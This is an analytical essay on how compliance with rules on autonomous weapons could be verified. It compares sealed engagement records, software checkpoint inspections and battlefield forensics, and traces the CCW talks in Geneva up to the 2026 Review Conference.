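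A war could also hide live trials. *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, a blog post by the commentator geopolemic, discusses a combat test of AI-guided drones with no data link or video feed. If that account is right, a console would have had no live picture to record.

The delay could also hurt honest states. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. They also describe how restraint in bombing cities collapsed in 1940, after German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. An army that wrongly believed enemy drones were choosing their own targets might switch on its own autonomous mode within days. A record released a year later would clear the accused state,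 but by then both sides would be using autonomous weapons.

### What states would have to reveal

Gubrud and Altmann assume that states will accept recording and inspections if these measures reveal only "strictly circumscribed" information and the costs are not excessive. In return, a state could show that it was complying and refute false accusations. Their case that the measures would protect secrets is fairly strong as long as nobody requests a record.

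Once an inquiry begins, a state that opens its records to reassure a rival can also reveal where to attack, a problem that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Footage might reveal how close a drone must fly before its camera can identify a tank, or how slowly its crew reacts. Inspectors who visit units to download data from the glass boxes would learn where those units are. The state could withhold sensitive parts of the record, as with the Hash Box, but it could also withhold the few seconds that matter to the inquiry. A treaty would have to specify what a state must always show, and armed forces would probably strongly contest that list.

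Cost is a smaller obstacle. At the Hash Box prototype's price, equipping a million drones would cost $100 million, although a rugged, tamper-resistant version would cost more.

Altmann considers political will the main problem. Dickow and colleagues use two games to explain why. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each fears that the other will cheat, so good verification can make agreement possible. In what they call a deadlock, both prefer the race even though they know the other will join it, so even good verification cannot help. They thought military robotics was in a deadlock in 2015, mainly because leading states saw the military benefits and gave too little weight to the dangers.

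NSCAI's position in 2021 fits that description. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission argued that a ban would deny the United States and its allies the benefits of autonomous weapons in future conflicts. If that is the real objection, improving the glass box will not resolve it.

Such preferences can change. Dickow and colleagues describe how scientists helped persuade first Washington and then Moscow that a race to build missile defenses would make both less safe. This led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Altmann gives a less encouraging example. Verifiability was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The government then commissioned the National Academies to study the technical questions. They published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has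 still not ratified the treaty.

### Drones by the million

The 2013 design suits a large drone that flies many missions and returns to a base where inspectors can examine it. Both sides in the Ukraine war depend on mass-produced drones, and Kallenborn explains that they need so many because their losses are so high. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a May 2025 paper, counts drones, uncrewed boats and submarines among the growing number of deployed weapons that contain AI.

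A large number of attacks would not by itself make the scheme unworkable. Reviewing a random sample of 300 records at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, whether the army had made ten thousand attacks or a million. Inspectors could also concentrate on control stations, because these outlast expendable drones.

Machine guidance in the final approach is a more serious problem, because the record of the human command covers less of the attack as drones take over more of it. Kallenborn notes that a drone can use machine vision to steer itself at the end of its flight while a human still selects the target. Suppose an operator selects a truck, the link drops, and the drone hits an ambulance parked beside it. The sealed record would show a proper decision to attack the truck. Only evidence from the site would reveal the mistake, and it might not show whether the drone had drifted off course or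 chosen a new target.

Some weapons, such as Russia's V2U attack drone, may receive no such command. If Russia joined the treaty and kept using the V2U without an operator, the only evidence of the violation under the scheme would be a missing record, which jamming might also explain.

### Two other ways to check

Under Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposal, inspectors would look for the autonomous mode itself. They would examine only the parts of a drone's software that control the use of force, such as the subsystem that releases the weapon, and trace where those parts get their instructions. The rest could stay secret, but inspectors would assume that any secret part might contain AI. If the weapon could receive an order to fire from a secret part, it would fail the inspection.

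To make this practical, designers would put a small program, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, between the weapon and everything else. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an order to fire from the same source. Existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way, so states would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new ones. The checkpoint can confirm that an order came from the control station, but not that a person sent it, because another computer there might have done so.

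Kallenborn's approach needs no cooperation from the accused state, because its evidence comes from watching the battlefield and taking apart recovered drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands very probably acted autonomously. But drones flying preset GPS routes can look like a coordinated swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, since an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous. His caution seems right for cheap drones, which are also the ones investigators are most likely to recover.

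| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records (Gubrud and Altmann) | A missing or altered record, or a recorded attack without a proper human command | Glass boxes on weapons and consoles; footage of selected attacks |
| Subsystem inspection (Mittelsteadt) | A path by which AI could order the weapon to fire | Code and hardware of the parts that control force |
| Observation and forensics (Kallenborn) | Signs that a weapon acted without a human | Battlefield sensors and recovered drones; no consent from the accused state |

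To catch software that a state loads after an inspection, Mittelsteadt suggests a device on the weapon that would regularly send an observer a hash of the weapon's code, or a sensor that would detect changes in the electromagnetic radiation from its computer. In research, engineers using a similar sensor detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time, but nobody had yet adapted the method to arms control. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if an army under continuous monitoring installed a routine update on the eve of a conflict, its rivals could take the alarm as proof that it was about to break the treaty. They suggest putting the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite, although an army would then have to replace the part to fix faults in the code.

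## How the proposal fared in the Geneva talks

Sealed records and software inspections both need the consent of the states they would check. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty adopted in 1980, and it has 128 members (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Most of its rules are in separate protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it.

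CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes this as a de facto veto and notes that the newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), Frank Sauer, an ICRAC member, reported the CCW's reputation as a place "where good ideas go to die a slow death". He noted that it had banned blinding lasers preventively, but that its landmine protocol was too weak for Canada and other governments, which negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty elsewhere, and that its talks on cluster munitions failed in 2011.

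The CCW's consensus rule makes verification especially hard to adopt, because the states with the most advanced weapons would have to agree to let others check them. Willing states could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines, but the leading military powers would probably not join. The organization would then hold sealed records only from the states least likely to cheat, and not from the armies whose attacks caused most of the disputes.

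### Before the advisory board

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to begin discussing autonomous weapons. On March 5, 2014, before the first meeting, Gubrud briefed the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament in New York for almost three hours. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General*, he warned of new arms races and argued that a ban could rest on the principles of human control, responsibility, dignity and sovereignty. The account does not mention the compliance scheme, so he may not have presented it.

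The United Nations' Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters would have been a good audience for the scheme, because its two subjects that year were emerging technologies and verification, according to *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014). At the same session it heard from David Keir, who ran the verification program at the research center VERTIC, and from Alexander Glaser of Princeton. But the board dealt with the two subjects separately. It placed autonomous weapons under emerging technologies, and its advice on verification technology mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction.

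One of the board's recommendations came close to Gubrud and Altmann's idea. The board wanted a study of armed drones that would consider how to make targeted strikes more transparent, as a confidence-building measure, and how to strengthen oversight of strikes away from active battlefields. Sealed recordings would suit that purpose. The board also praised Britain and Norway's nuclear disarmament project, which Altmann later chose as a model for testing the glass boxes.

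### An answer to the doubters

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their post on the ICRAC website in reply to doubts raised at a CCW meeting of experts. Participants there often said that no state would let inspectors read its software. The two physicists feared that "nice, but it's unverifiable" would become the standard answer to calls for a ban.

Gubrud and Altmann answered that inspectors could verify meaningful human control, which diplomats were already discussing, rather than the absence of autonomy. They still wanted states to declare fully autonomous weapons illegal, but thought the treaty could implement that ban by requiring human control.

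Gubrud admitted in the post that their paper "has not received wide recognition". The website dates the post April 14, 2014, but it is probably from April 2015. Gubrud mentions a CCW meeting then in progress, and the first one was held on May 13 to 16, 2014, according to the campaign, or in March 2014, according to the UN report. Neither date fits a post from April 2014. He also writes that ICRAC members worked on the compliance measures "two years ago", and the paper came out in May 2013.

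Inspectors can verify human control only if states agree to require it, in terms precise enough to compare with a record. This weakness in the argument became more visible as the talks went on. In 2016 Sauer described the commitment to meaningful human control as almost a mantra at the CCW, but in 2019 some of the most important military powers were rejecting even the shorter phrase "human control".

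### Citations of the problem

Sauer cited the working paper in an endnote. He wrote that a few arms control experts were already thinking about the problem of the software switch. He also expected weaker restrictions, such as a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects, to need new verification methods. Near the end he suggested that arms control would increasingly have to target practices instead of hardware, which is what Gubrud and Altmann had tried to do. The citation is sympathetic, but Sauer was their colleague in the same small organization, so it is little evidence of how far the idea had spread.

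CCW members had held three informal meetings of experts by December 2016, when they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group first met in 2017. Regina Surber reported on its March 2019 session for the ICT4Peace foundation (2019). She found that most governments thought human control was necessary in detecting, selecting, tracking and attacking targets. The United States objected that the term "human control" had too many interpretations, and Russia called it subjective and open to political misuse. Surber thought such objections might also be a tactic to avoid an agreement.

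She cited Gubrud and Altmann on the difficulty of verifying a binding treaty. She wrote that autonomy cannot be seen from outside, and that even if a weapon allows a human to intervene, it is hard to ensure that anyone does, because its owner could change the software after the operation. She left out the paper's proposed solution, a sealed record of the attack, which changing the software afterwards would not alter.

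To avoid the problem, Surber suggested a political declaration without legal force. States could use it to agree on what human control means, set minimum requirements for it and share good practices. Some governments saw such a text as the final goal and others as a step toward a treaty. A declaration would be much easier to negotiate because no state would have to admit inspectors. But it would give governments no new evidence about a rival's drones unless it also included voluntary measures, such as Altmann's later proposal to deposit hashes with an intermediary.

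Mittelsteadt's 2021 study of AI verification likewise cites the ICRAC post for its description of the problem. That is fair, since he had a different solution to offer, but it helped make the proposal better known for the problem it describes than for its solution.

In 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) published *Verifying LAWS Regulation*, a four-page overview for policy makers of the challenges of verification and possible solutions if states adopted binding rules, for instance in a new CCW protocol. According to its abstract, the paper is not meant to present a verification regime, such as the one Gubrud and Altmann had sketched six years earlier.

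Among the diplomats, "verification" could have a different meaning. The chair's summary in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) mentions a need to confirm through "testing and verification" that weapons are reliable and predictable. This is verification in the engineering sense, in which an army checks its own equipment before using it. Some delegations also asked for more openness about national legal reviews, in which a government decides whether a new weapon is lawful. Neither practice would let another state find out what happened in an attack.

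According to the same summary, delegations noted that a human judgment had to be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. Sealed records could help to apply this idea, because the two glass boxes would record the time between the final command and the shot. The records would not determine how long an interval is acceptable, and the summary does not give a figure.

### Investigations at home

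Altmann wrote in 2024 that verifiability was not yet prominent in the debate. That year the GGE began work under a new mandate the members had given it in 2023. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW 2025), so it could draft possible rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft as of December 18, 2025, would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To do so, they should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make autonomously. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. States should also test their weapons, train their users and provide interfaces that operators can understand.

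The provision most relevant to verification, at the end of the draft, requires states to ensure "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law. Each government would investigate its own forces, and the draft gives no international body the right to see the evidence or start an inquiry.

It also does not require a state to record its attacks. A conscientious army might keep video and command logs anyway, because an effective investigation would need some evidence. But the state would keep these records itself, and no outside organization would hold hashes of them, so a state investigating itself could alter or lose an awkward recording without anyone abroad knowing.

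The GGE's draft also accepts weapons that make several attacks by themselves within limits set by people. Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 treaty would ban these weapons because it requires a human decision for each attack. Their recording system could be adapted to the GGE's weaker rule. For example, a commander might send a drone to hunt radar transmitters for up to 40 minutes and allow it three attacks. The control station could seal those limits at launch. If the drone's glass box later showed a fourth attack 52 minutes after launch, inspectors would know that the drone had exceeded both limits.

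In one respect this would be easier than verifying the original treaty, because inspectors would compare numbers rather than judge whether an operator had thought about a target. But a state could easily defeat the check by writing generous limits into every mission. If the commander had allowed 100 attacks over six hours, a record showing 100 attacks in that time would pass inspection.

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria welcomed the agreement but regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations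 had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

At the same meeting Russia called human control an important means of complying with humanitarian law, but said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Sealed records would be of little use under that position, because inspectors would have no common standard to apply to them. One government might count an order for each attack as human control, while another might count switching the weapon on.

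The final text may still have made such records more useful. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the text's description of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. Whether the rules apply to a drone could therefore depend on what a human decided before a particular attack. An engagement record would contain evidence of those decisions, so a state could use it to show that its drone was outside the definition, instead of asking other states to take its word.

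### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members had to decide what to do with the elements at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from November 16 to 20. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. That majority would have been enough to pass a decision in the General Assembly, but in Geneva any of the five that belonged to the CCW could block one.

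The proposals for the next mandate differed widely. The United States wanted a text without legal force. It argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a protocol by 2028.

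| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A text of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

The campaigners' demands were mainly about the legal form of the agreement, its deadline and the weapons it should cover. Løvold reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a strict one-year limit and called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". During the conference the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, a different body from ICRAC) warned in a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.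 The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

Those two bans would need different kinds of verification. Video of an attack, or evidence from the site, could often show that a weapon had aimed at a person. But a sealed record of one attack would reveal little about how predictably the weapon would behave in new situations. To judge that, inspectors would need test results or access to the weapon itself, which would require the intrusive inspections that Gubrud and Altmann wanted to avoid.

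The conference endorsed the experts' elements and gave the group two more years. The group is to write, by consensus, a text that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. This goes a step further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of such a text. But the decision avoids the word "negotiate", and Ziegler calls the result only a minimal consensus. The members were so divided that they failed to adopt even the conference's agenda and rules of procedure.

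The experts' report, due in 2028, is to recommend what form the text should take, including whether states should adopt it as a legally binding protocol. The group must also agree on that recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia could prevent it from proposing a protocol. Even if states adopted one, some members might not join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026.

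According to 日本時事新聞, the group's mandate is to consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. The newspaper does not list verification as a task, but a government could propose sealed records as one of the measures to help states implement the law, either as a duty in a protocol or as a voluntary measure in a weaker text. It could first do so at the session of March 1 to 5, 2027.
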